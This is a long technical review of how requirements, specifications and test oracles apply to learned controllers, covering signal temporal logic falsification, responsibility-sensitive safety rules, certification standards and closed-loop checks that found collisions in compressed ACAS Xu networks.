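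Recorded pairs of observation and action are a sample of S, because they describe the machine's inputs and outputs. The people who produced them had R in mind and knew things about the world that the recording may lack. A driver who felt the tyres slip might have braked at 30 metres, and another driver on a dry road at 20. If the images do not show whether the road was wet, the data contain different actions for what looks like the same situation, and training will produce some compromise between them.

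Berry adds that D must then include the assumption that the data are true and representative of the real world. Whether a written program meets its specification is a question of logic, but once S includes data about the world, it becomes an empirical question. Berry also describes work by Rahimi and colleagues, who compile a benchmark for concepts that are hard to specify, such as "pedestrian", and use it to look for gaps in a data set. They might find, for example, that the data set contains nobody on a scooter, but only if the benchmark includes scooters.

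Berry takes the specification to consist of the measures people use to evaluate the system, the criteria for acceptable values, and the facts about the system's context that justify those criteria. He proposes this because some tasks are easy to state but can't be reduced to a rule. For example, a single sentence can describe the task of finding stop signs in images, but nobody can write a rule that picks out all the images with stop signs and no others.

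In his example, a classifier receives 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign images that it found, is 190/200, or 95%. Its precision, the share of the returned images that are correct, is 190/400, or 47.5%. It also leaves a person 60% fewer images to search.

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how the classifier is used. If it collects images for training another classifier, people can go through the 400 images and throw out the 210 wrong ones. This is much quicker than searching all 1,000, so the low precision is tolerable. If the classifier runs in a self-driving car, nobody has time to check its output before the car must brake, and each false alarm means an unnecessary stop that might cause a rear-end collision. For the car, Berry suggests requiring at least the recall and precision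 that human experts achieve, which he guesses to be about 99% each.

Berry maps this onto D, S ⊢ R. R is the requirement to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would. S is the measures and criteria, and D is whatever facts are needed to get from S to R. In Jackson's usage, however, this R is still a condition on the machine's output, whereas the requirement on the world is that the car stops where it should and hits nobody. Meeting that requirement takes further assumptions. Berry writes that a car whose classifier matches human recall and precision will have no more accidents than a human driver. This follows only if the classifier's mistakes occur in situations no more dangerous than those where people make theirs. At 95% recall, the classifier misses 10 of 200 stop-sign images. If these are blurred frames from ten different streets, the car will probably recognise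 each sign a moment later, but if all ten show the same half-hidden sign at a busy junction, the car may drive past that sign every time.

Berry does not expect the criteria to settle every case. If one measure narrowly misses its threshold and the others comfortably exceed theirs, somebody has to judge whether the system is good enough, and he regards that judgement as a normal part of engineering.

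### Properties written after training

Engineers can also write an exact condition on the network once it exists, for example that it outputs full braking whenever the reported distance is at most 20 metres and the speed is between 10 and 15 metres per second. Analysis software can sometimes prove such an open-loop property for every input in the range, which no number of individual tests could do. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods industry and regulators are exploring as evidence for certification.

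Of the candidates, these properties look most like a specification in Jackson's sense. But nobody derived the network's behaviour from them, and a network with ten proven properties can do anything on inputs the ten do not cover. The properties also concern only reports and commands, so the wet-road collision is still possible.

### Official standards and guidance

For road vehicles, the most relevant international standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed, and it counts an insufficient specification as one of their causes, so it is the closest official counterpart to the idea of a wrongly derived specification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification" rather than a full standard, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for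 AI systems and their data. Developers using either document must still decide what the vehicle should do. Berry cites Salay and Czarnecki's observation that an older standard, ISO 26262, prescribes no single complete specification for an automated vehicle, only a collection of specifications for development processes and individual properties.

Aviation had more to change, because its software standards rely on tracing code back to written requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain why one of the usual checks on testing, measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, fails for neural networks. Every neuron takes some part in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

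In place of a detailed specification, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA defines this as all planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also generalise well enough and be robust. Applicants must define and check the quality of their data, measure performance on independent data sets, and quantify limits on how much worse the component might perform on unseen inputs. This is much like the combination of data and measures that Kästner and Berry propose. The definition takes the component's requirements as given, so engineers still have to derive them correctly at the level of the whole aircraft system.

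The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications. One is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needed too much computing. A wrong answer would do little harm because the pilot decides. The old algorithm can in effect serve as the specification here, since engineers can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's. A controller that learned from rewards usually has no earlier algorithm to be compared with.

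An FAA-supported effort to find a more general basis for approval produced the Overarching Properties, three conditions that an applicant would have to show are met. The condition called "intent" is that the behaviour the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. The other two are that the implementation matches the defined behaviour and that any extra parts do no unacceptable harm. The "intent" condition separates the question of whether the specification S secures the requirements R from whether the machine meets S. An applicant with a policy trained on rewards would first have to define the policy's intended behaviour, and a list of reward weights would hardly count as a definition.

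The European rules were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA published Issue 2 of its guidance, the *AI Concept Paper*, in March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would at first accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at the two highest levels of criticality. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI regulations, detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A further proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of Issue 3, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning for the first time.

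The industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is behind schedule. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and the committee's slides from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By autumn 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

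## How can a test check the requirement itself?

Even when nobody has written a specification for a learned controller, people can usually say what they want to be true in the world, and testers can check whether it is. They need a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether a run passed. An oracle for the braking car's specification S compares the reported distance with the brake command, while an oracle for the requirement R has to establish whether the car hit anybody.

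### What the oracle has to measure

Jackson uses the term *designation* for a rule that ties a term to something recognisable in the world. For example, "collision" might mean that some part of the car touches a person's body, clothing or anything the person is carrying. Designations are written in ordinary language because they connect formal terms to the world. No proof can show that a designation is right, but engineers can check whether different people watching the same event would apply it the same way.

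"Distance" needs a designation too. A simulator may store a car's position as a single point, such as its centre. If the car is 4.5 metres long, its front bumper is 2.25 metres ahead of that point. Suppose R requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and the oracle measures from centre to centre. The oracle could then record 2.1 metres and pass the run even though the bumper has already struck the pedestrian.

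The measurements should not come from the controller's own sensors. If the car's camera misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from the car's log, and an oracle that reads the log will pass a run in which the car hits the pedestrian. On a test track, engineers can fit separate positioning equipment to the car and to a dummy. In a simulator, they can read the true positions directly. In the slides *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, Fainekos (2023) calls this the main benefit of simulation-based testing. One of his examples is the requirement that a car should not crash within five seconds even if its estimate of its own position is badly wrong and it has failed to detect a visible object. A tester needs to know the car's true position to tell that the estimate is wrong.

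These positions describe only the simulated world, so an oracle for R can reveal the wet-road collision only if the simulation includes a wet road.

The test has to be closed-loop, so the oracle evaluates a whole run. Testers therefore need a way to state requirements about quantities that change over time.

### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe it as an extension of linear temporal logic to real-valued signals and continuous time. An STL formula compares measured quantities with thresholds and joins the comparisons with terms such as "and", "always" and "eventually", often with a time window attached. Each run then has a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates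 it. The size of ρ is the margin. The rules for calculating it are short:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 2 | distance − 2 |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the smallest ρ(A) in the time window |
| eventually A | the largest ρ(A) in the time window |

Suppose R is that the car always keeps at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, and the simulator records distances of 12, 6, 2.5 and 3 metres. Subtracting 2 gives margins of 10, 4, 0.5 and 1. Because the car must always keep this distance, ρ is the smallest margin, +0.5. In another run the distances are 12, 6 and 1.6 metres. The margins are 10, 4 and −0.4, so ρ = −0.4 and the run fails by 40 centimetres.

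Suppose the car must also eventually slow to 0.2 metres per second or less, and its speeds in the passing run were 10, 6, 2 and 0. The margins are −9.8, −5.8, −1.8 and +0.2, and the value for "eventually" is the largest of these, +0.2. For the two conditions joined by "and", ρ is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.2.

That last step compares metres with metres per second. The sign of ρ is still correct, but its size now depends on the choice of units. If a formula limits both a car's speed and its engine speed, a car 20 km/h below the first limit and 500 revolutions per minute below the second has a ρ of 20. The engine could speed up by 400 revolutions per minute without changing ρ. Researchers call this the scale problem.

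The simulator can also miss a shorter distance between readings. If the car and pedestrian move at 15 metres per second relative to each other and the simulator records the distance every tenth of a second, the distance could fall to 1.75 metres between two successive readings of 2.5 metres.

### Searching for a violation

The robustness value ρ distinguishes a run in which the car stops 10 metres short from one in which it stops 10 centimetres short, while a pass or fail result does not. A program can therefore use ρ to search for worse runs, a process called falsification. The program picks an initial state and a set of inputs, simulates the run, calculates ρ, and uses the result to choose what to try next. It stops when ρ falls below zero, which means it has found a violation, or when it runs out of time.

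*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets ten numbers, seven for the throttle over time and three for the brake. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three of the seven points, the speed peaks at 119.6, so ρ is about +0.4. Full throttle at all seven points raises the peak to 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2 and the search has found a violation. Because ρ consists of nested minimums and maximums, it can change abruptly and have many local minima. Most tools therefore treat the simulator as a black box and use search methods that need no derivatives.

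The search needs limits on how the controller's environment can behave. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead (*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). If the car ahead can drive backwards on a motorway, no controller can be safe and finding a violation is trivial. Qin and colleagues therefore also write the limits on other road users in STL, then use reinforcement learning to train those road users to make the controller fail. The training rewards them for a failure only if they stay within the limits. These limits are domain assumptions, so the search looks for a run in which D is true and R is false. Testers can also vary the assumptions, as a later section explains.

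Recent tools need far fewer simulations than older ones. Researchers compare them on the benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a recurring competition whose systems include a neural network that controls a magnetically levitated magnet. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) run one random experiment and fit a model to the system's behaviour. They turn the model into explicit equations, calculate the input that should produce the lowest ρ, and try that input on the real system. If it causes no violation, they add the new run to the data and fit the model again. On the 2024 benchmarks, this method took orders of magnitude fewer experiments than tools that search without modelling the system's dynamics.

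Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to propose the inputs. The model is given the names of the signals, the earlier runs, and the moment in each run that determined ρ. Their tool needed the fewest simulations on average for 14 of the 21 specifications in the 2025 benchmarks, and on six it typically found a violation in the first simulation. A numerical optimiser has no results to work from before its first run, but a language model can use a signal name such as "throttle" to choose inputs likely to make a car go fast. The benchmarks are public, so they may also have been in the model's training data.

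Both results cover conventional systems as well as neural networks, so neither is a success rate for learned controllers. The competition also mainly measures speed. Fainekos notes that, as of 2021, every problem in it was known to have a violation. In practice, testers do not know whether a violation exists, and Manganaris and colleagues point out that a search that finds none guarantees nothing. A later section discusses how much confidence such a search should give.

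### Mistakes in the formula

Falsification takes the formula as given, but people make mistakes when they write formulas. *ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) reports a study in which 20 students with little or no experience of requirements and 10 people from industry with some experience turned ten English sentences about a car into formulas. The participants used a graphical tool after a 90-second tutorial. Experts graded the formulas from 1 to 5, with 5 for a completely accurate formula and 4 for an inaccurate one that automated tools could help to correct. The students averaged 4.43 and the industry group 4.76. Participants did not spend longer on the tasks they got wrong, which Hoxha and colleagues take as a sign that the participants were unaware of their mistakes.

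Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran an automatic debugger on 87 formulas from this study. It makes three checks in turn, and a formula that fails one goes back to its writer:

| Check | What is wrong with a formula that fails | Number that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | every run satisfies it, or no run can | 5 |
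| Redundancy | one of the conditions joined by "and" follows from the others | 9 |
| Vacuity | part of the formula makes no difference to the verdict | 5 |

The debugger found a fault in 19 of the 87 formulas, or 22%, and the other 68 passed. This is not the participants' error rate, because thirty people with ten tasks each could have written up to 300 formulas, and the debugger detects only some kinds of error.

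One of the tasks that Hoxha and colleagues set was to require that the car exceeds a speed of 100 within 30 seconds and then stays above it for another 20. A participant wrote, in effect:

eventually, within 30 s: (speed > 100 *implies* always, for the next 20 s: speed > 100)

In logic, "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the part in brackets is true at any moment when the speed is 100 or less. A parked car therefore satisfies the formula immediately. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, then it stays above 100 for 20 seconds from the start, so the formula is also true and every possible run passes. The writer should have used "and" instead of "implies". Someone with a background in formal logic made the same mistake in a separate online survey where people wrote the formulas directly, so the graphical tool was not to blame.

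The debugging paper seems to contain the same confusion. One of its test requirements is that the car's speed exceeds 80 within 10 seconds "and from that point on" the engine speed stays below 4,500. The printed formula has "implies" where the English has "and", so a car that starts from rest satisfies it whatever its engine does later.

The debugger found another mistake only by luck. The task was to write a formula requiring that, at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed goes over 100 within the next 10 seconds. One participant wrote this correctly but added a condition that the speed must be over 100 throughout those 40 seconds. The debugger reported the correct part as redundant because it follows from the stricter condition. If the participant had written only the stricter condition, the formula would have passed all three checks, and a car that accelerated normally from rest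 would have failed the test.

A run can also satisfy a sound formula trivially. Dokhanchi and colleagues tested a simulated automatic gearbox against the requirement that after a shift into first gear, the gearbox does not shift out again within 2.5 seconds. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, it never shifted into first gear during the period being checked. Those runs satisfied the requirement without testing it, so at most six runs would have supported a report of 2,000 passes.

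In a later study, *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of STL constraints for a simple game of capture-the-flag and asked whether the constraints would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This tested how well people read formulas, so it does not replicate the earlier study, but it suggests that having a colleague review a formula is weak protection against errors. Language models can now translate English into STL, though *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need accurate human supervision.

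A more practical safeguard is to test the oracle on a few runs whose correct verdict is obvious. For instance, a run with a parked car would have immediately shown that the formula with "implies" was wrong.

### When two oracles disagree

A well-written formula can still express the wrong requirement. Fainekos argues that "never crash" is not enough for testing a self-driving car, because another driver can cause a crash that no controller could avoid. Testers need to know which exceptions the requirement should include.

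Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, offers an answer. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each rule as a pair. One part is a condition that a car can check at once, such as a safe distance, and the other is a "proper response" to carry out when the condition is about to fail. Ideally, somebody proves that the response then prevents a collision. The proof relies on assumptions about other drivers, so it is a satisfaction argument. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

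d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/2b − v₂²/2c,

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time t and then brakes at b or more, and the car in front never brakes harder than c.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote RSS rules in STL and compared them with a simple collision-avoidance condition on the same runs. They simulated a car with a camera, radar and lidar on a straight three-lane highway for 10 seconds at a time, while two other cars manoeuvred at random. The collision-avoidance condition counted a collision whenever another car came closer than a fixed distance, both lengthways and sideways. The RSS formula put limits on how the tested car accelerated, braked and moved sideways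 once the distances became unsafe. They ran 1,000 random tests:

| | Collision avoidance satisfied | Collision avoidance violated |
|---|---|---|
| RSS satisfied | 387 | 384 |
| RSS violated | 19 | 210 |

The two oracles disagreed on 403 runs, or 40%. In 384 of these, another car came too close although the tested car had responded as RSS prescribes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call these runs "meaningless" and would discard them. That is reasonable when looking for faults in the controller, since the other cars moved at random and could cut in front of it. But a passenger wants no collision, whoever is to blame. If some of these runs ended in real collisions, R was violated even though the car followed the rule, because the rule's assumptions about other drivers were false.

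In the other 19 runs, the tested car broke the rule but the cars stayed far enough apart, so a collision oracle would have passed these runs. The tested car might have accelerated too hard just as the car ahead happened to speed up. Such runs are useful warnings because the same behaviour could cause a crash if the other driver did something else.

The results in the table depend on how both formulas were written. Hekmatnejad and colleagues do not give the distances that counted as a collision, so the 594 violations of collision avoidance may include many near misses. Their printed formula also joins the conditions for the two other cars with "and", so it is violated only if both cars are too close at the same moment. If the software used this formula, a run in which the tested car hit only one of them would have counted as satisfying collision avoidance.

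The parameter values in the RSS formula are domain assumptions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a response time t of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration a of 4.5 m/s² and a minimum braking rate b of 4 m/s² for the rear car, and a maximum braking rate c of 2.5 m/s² for the front car. They warn that these values may not be realistic. With them, a car travelling at 25 metres per second behind one at 20 needs a gap of 26 metres. If the front car could brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would be 81 metres. An oracle that sets c to 2.5 m/s² would therefore classify a gap of 40 metres as safe, even though a sudden stop ahead could cause a collision.

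Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used each formula to guide a search. In 1,000 runs guided by the collision-avoidance condition, 980 violated that condition and 594 violated RSS. In 350 runs guided by the RSS formula, only 58 (17%) violated RSS, compared with 23% in random testing. The searches differed in length, so the comparison is rough, but the RSS formula's robustness value seems to have been a poor guide to RSS violations. The scale problem may be part of the reason, since the formula mixes distances, speeds and accelerations. An oracle that judges runs well can therefore be a poor guide for finding violations, and testers may do better to use a different formula for the search.

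### When many behaviours are acceptable

Testers of ordinary software can often compare an output with the one correct answer. Zhang, Song and colleagues point out in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* that a learned controller has no such answer. They imagine two controllers that balance a pole, neither of which is plainly incorrect. Controller A steadies the pole in 10 seconds on average but overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while controller B takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5 degrees.

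A requirement removes some of this difficulty because it does not have to identify the best behaviour. If a pole that leans more than 10 degrees would hit somebody, A fails and B passes, regardless of their speeds. People must still decide how far the pole may lean, because a better oracle cannot set that limit.

Zhang and colleagues ask a narrower question: does the software that trains controllers have bugs? Their oracle uses Lyapunov theory, under which a system is stable if some quantity, like energy, always falls until the system comes to rest. They generate 20 artificial systems for which they already know such a quantity, V, and a controller that makes it fall. The software under test then trains a controller for each system, with a higher reward for lower V. The oracle runs each learned controller for one step from each of 800 random states and checks whether V falls. In the strictest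 setting, a controller is good only if V falls in all 800 cases, and the oracle reports a bug if fewer than 75% of the controllers are good.

They tried this on 112 versions of three well-known training programs, half with deliberately inserted bugs. The strictest setting detected 45 of the 56 buggy versions and wrongly reported bugs in 15 of the 56 correct ones, for an accuracy of 77%. A panel of three people, who judged recordings of trained controllers by their own idea of a faulty state, reported bugs in 38 of the 56 buggy versions and 38 of the 56 correct ones, for an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance.

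The result for the Lyapunov oracle is less solid than 112 cases suggest. The 56 correct versions are copies of three programs with harmless changes, such as instructions that do nothing. For one of them, TD3, the oracle at its strictest setting reported a bug in all 30 versions, correct or not. Slightly looser settings avoided most or all of the false alarms but missed more bugs, and Zhang and colleagues regard the choice of setting as an open problem.

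This oracle does not check whether a deployed controller meets a requirement, or even whether that controller is stable. Training software could pass the test and still produce a car that hits the pedestrian on a wet road, if the simulator used for training never includes rain.

Engineers could apply the same energy check to the controller they plan to use, but it would still only test stability. A steering controller might return the car smoothly to the centre of its lane every time, even with a pedestrian standing there. Engineers need a further argument to show that the system meets R. If V never rises, the system can never reach a state where V is higher than at the start. R is then guaranteed if V is higher than its starting value in every state that R forbids. For the car, this means the state has to include the pedestrian's position. The argument also depends on V falling from every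 state the system might reach, which 800 samples cannot establish, and on a correct model of how the car and the pedestrian move, which is again a domain assumption.

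## What did closed-loop checks of collision-avoidance networks find?

Researchers have made both open-loop and closed-loop checks of a set of neural networks that are a compressed version of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration started as a successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. The ACAS Xa version advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns. For several years, most research on the networks was open-loop and checked their advice at single moments. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then made a closed-loop check by searching for whole encounters that end in a collision, and usually found one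 in less than a minute.

### From the requirement to the networks

The requirement is that no near mid-air collision occurs, meaning that two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that no system can always achieve this, because no advice will help if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and already too close. A fair test therefore has to check whether the system failed when safe advice was available.

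The designers began with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities and costs. For ACAS X, the probabilities describe how aircraft are likely to climb, descend or turn. The costs express the requirement, as reward functions do for driving. They give first priority to avoiding a near mid-air collision and lower priority to avoiding unnecessary alerts, because alerts disrupt the pilot's work.

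A computer then solves the model and stores the results in a lookup table, which holds a score for each possible advisory at each point on a grid of situations. For ACAS Xu, a situation consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the table has 120 million grid points with five scores each.

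The original tables needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned them to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 neural networks, which take up about 5 megabytes in total, to reproduce the scores. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost, and has six layers of 50 neurons.

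| Step | What serves as the specification | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model | probabilities and costs | aircraft behave as the probabilities predict, and the costs weigh collisions properly against alerts |
| Lookup table | the best scores under the model | the grid is fine enough for the situations between its points |
| Neural networks | the table | errors in copying the table are harmless |

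These networks have a complete specification, unlike a driving policy trained on rewards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach to certification that treats the table as that specification. The table gives an output for each input on the grid, as Jackson would want, but it came from an optimisation, not from a deduction that it prevents collisions.

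### Checks of a single decision

Ten open-loop properties that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, with a verification tool called Reluplex, became a standard test for such tools. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching the "ownship", the aircraft that carries the system. In full, it applies when:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
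- its heading relative to the ownship's is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way;
- the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not be the network's preferred advisory.

This property has little to do with avoiding a collision. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is certain whatever the network advises. A tool could prove that the network satisfies the property for all of these inputs, and the requirement would still fail for every input where the altitudes match.

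The advice that matters came from the network half a minute earlier, and this property does not cover it. Even a property about that earlier moment would not establish how the aircraft moves in response or whether the next advisory, a second later, reverses the turn. Open-loop properties are still useful for comparing verification tools and catching absurd outputs.

### Searching backwards from a collision

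A closed loop can be checked by calculating everywhere the aircraft could go from a set of initial states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that an exact calculation is generally intractable for a neural-network controller, so tools calculate a larger set guaranteed to contain all the reachable states. If this larger set contains no collision, the system is safe. A collision in the set may be real, or it may appear only because the set includes states the aircraft can't reach.

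Bak and Tran avoided this problem by rounding the state and searching backwards:

1. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before running a network. At first they rounded to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, and one run of the network shows which. The size and design of the network no longer matter much.
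2. They divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 small regions, according to position, the two speeds, the ownship's heading, the previous advisory and whether the aircraft were level with each other or converging vertically.
3. For each region they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a given advisory was in force. They ran the networks on the rounded states in that earlier region, kept those that would really have produced the advisory, and discarded the others.
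4. They repeated the calculation, second by second, until no earlier states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the latter case they had a complete path from a normal start to a collision, at least for the rounded system.
5. They ran the original networks, without rounding, from the start of that path. If the aircraft still collided, the counterexample was real. If not, they halved the size of the rounding steps, one quantity at a time, and searched again.

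They proved that this process must eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a real collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original networks, but an engineer could install the rounded version on the aircraft, where it would behave like a large lookup table and the proof would cover the system in use.

The search assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second without changing speed, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These favourable assumptions weaken any proof of safety, because real flights will violate them, but they make a counterexample more convincing, because a noisy sensor or a slow response can't have caused the collision.

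The method also checks for collisions only once a second, so it can miss some that happen between checks.

### The collisions

In one encounter, the intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flew at 114. The ownship had already cleared the intruder's path. The positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. But when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the networks began to advise right turns, which took the ownship back into the intruder's path. After 54 seconds, the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

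In another encounter, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that the system's range may be too short for such a slow aircraft, but the geometry suggests that the ownship turned the wrong way. When the turn began, it was about 6,200 feet from the intruder's flight path. At 140 feet per second, a weak turn follows a circle with a radius of about 5,400 feet. A weak left turn would have brought the ownship some 3,500 feet closer to the path before it was flying parallel to it, leaving 2,700 feet to spare. A weak right turn needed about 7,300 feet, more than the distance available. The networks advised weak right turns for most of the encounter, but the system could also advise weak left turns, so the collision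 was avoidable at the existing range.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found a real counterexample at 964 feet per second, in which the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, 1.5 feet less than the required separation. They also found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before it, the advisory had jumped from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

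Random simulation would probably have missed the less extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but most had none when the aircraft were converging vertically. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, the slowest intruder involved in a collision was flying at 928 feet per second, far above the 390 that the backward search found.

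How serious these collisions are depends on how one reads the requirement. If the system must never allow a collision when safe advice exists, a single collision in such a case violates the requirement. But the decision model minimised a probability, and the developers judged the system by how much it reduced collisions across many simulated encounters. By that standard, a system that caused a few collisions could still succeed if it prevented many more. Encounters like the one with the right turn, where an ownship at 83 knots met an intruder at 660 knots, must be rare. Still, the networks' training range included these speeds, and an average would not show that the system had turned an aircraft into danger.

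The result applies to a compressed research version of an early prototype. It does not show that the ACAS Xu defined by current industry standards, or any system in service, has these faults.

### The table, the compression or the properties?

Bak and Tran did not run the original lookup table in these encounters, so their results cannot show whether the networks copied a bad advisory from it or introduced one. There is evidence of both in related systems.

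Jeannin and colleagues directly examined the table of a 2015 version of ACAS Xa. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions in which an intruder cannot come too close if the pilot follows the advisory. For example, after "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the ownship accelerates upwards to that rate and then holds it. The intruder is safe if it stays outside a disc-shaped zone that moves along this path. The researchers proved with a theorem prover that advisories chosen by these regions never lead to a near mid-air collision, as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) stresses that this theorem depends entirely on how the regions are defined.

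They then compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where the table's advisory was outside its safe region but another advisory would have been safe. In one example, with no delay, the ownship was climbing and would have passed the descending intruder safely, but the table's advisory was "do not climb". Obeying it put the aircraft on a collision course and led to a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The team traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving it.

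The 2.3% figure overstates the danger because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. But the analysis does show that a table used as a specification can be derived wrongly. A network that copied the "do not climb" entry perfectly would satisfy its specification and still bring the aircraft together.

Compressing the table into a network also introduces errors. Christensen and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of ACAS Xu, the two best network designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. These percentages do not show how many of the disagreements were dangerous. The jump in advice at 180 degrees looks like a compression fault, because a table can store the same scores for −180 and 180 degrees, but nothing forces the scores to match in a network that treats the angle as an ordinary number.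 Running the same encounter with the table would show whether compression caused the jump.

The properties did not cause any collision, but they were the wrong ones for establishing safety. An open-loop property can be enough if somebody derives it from the requirement. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* for VerticalCAS, their simplified open-source system based loosely on an early ACAS Xa. They called an advisory "safeable" if the intruder is safe now or if a stronger or reversed advisory a second later could still make it safe. If the system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never comes too close.

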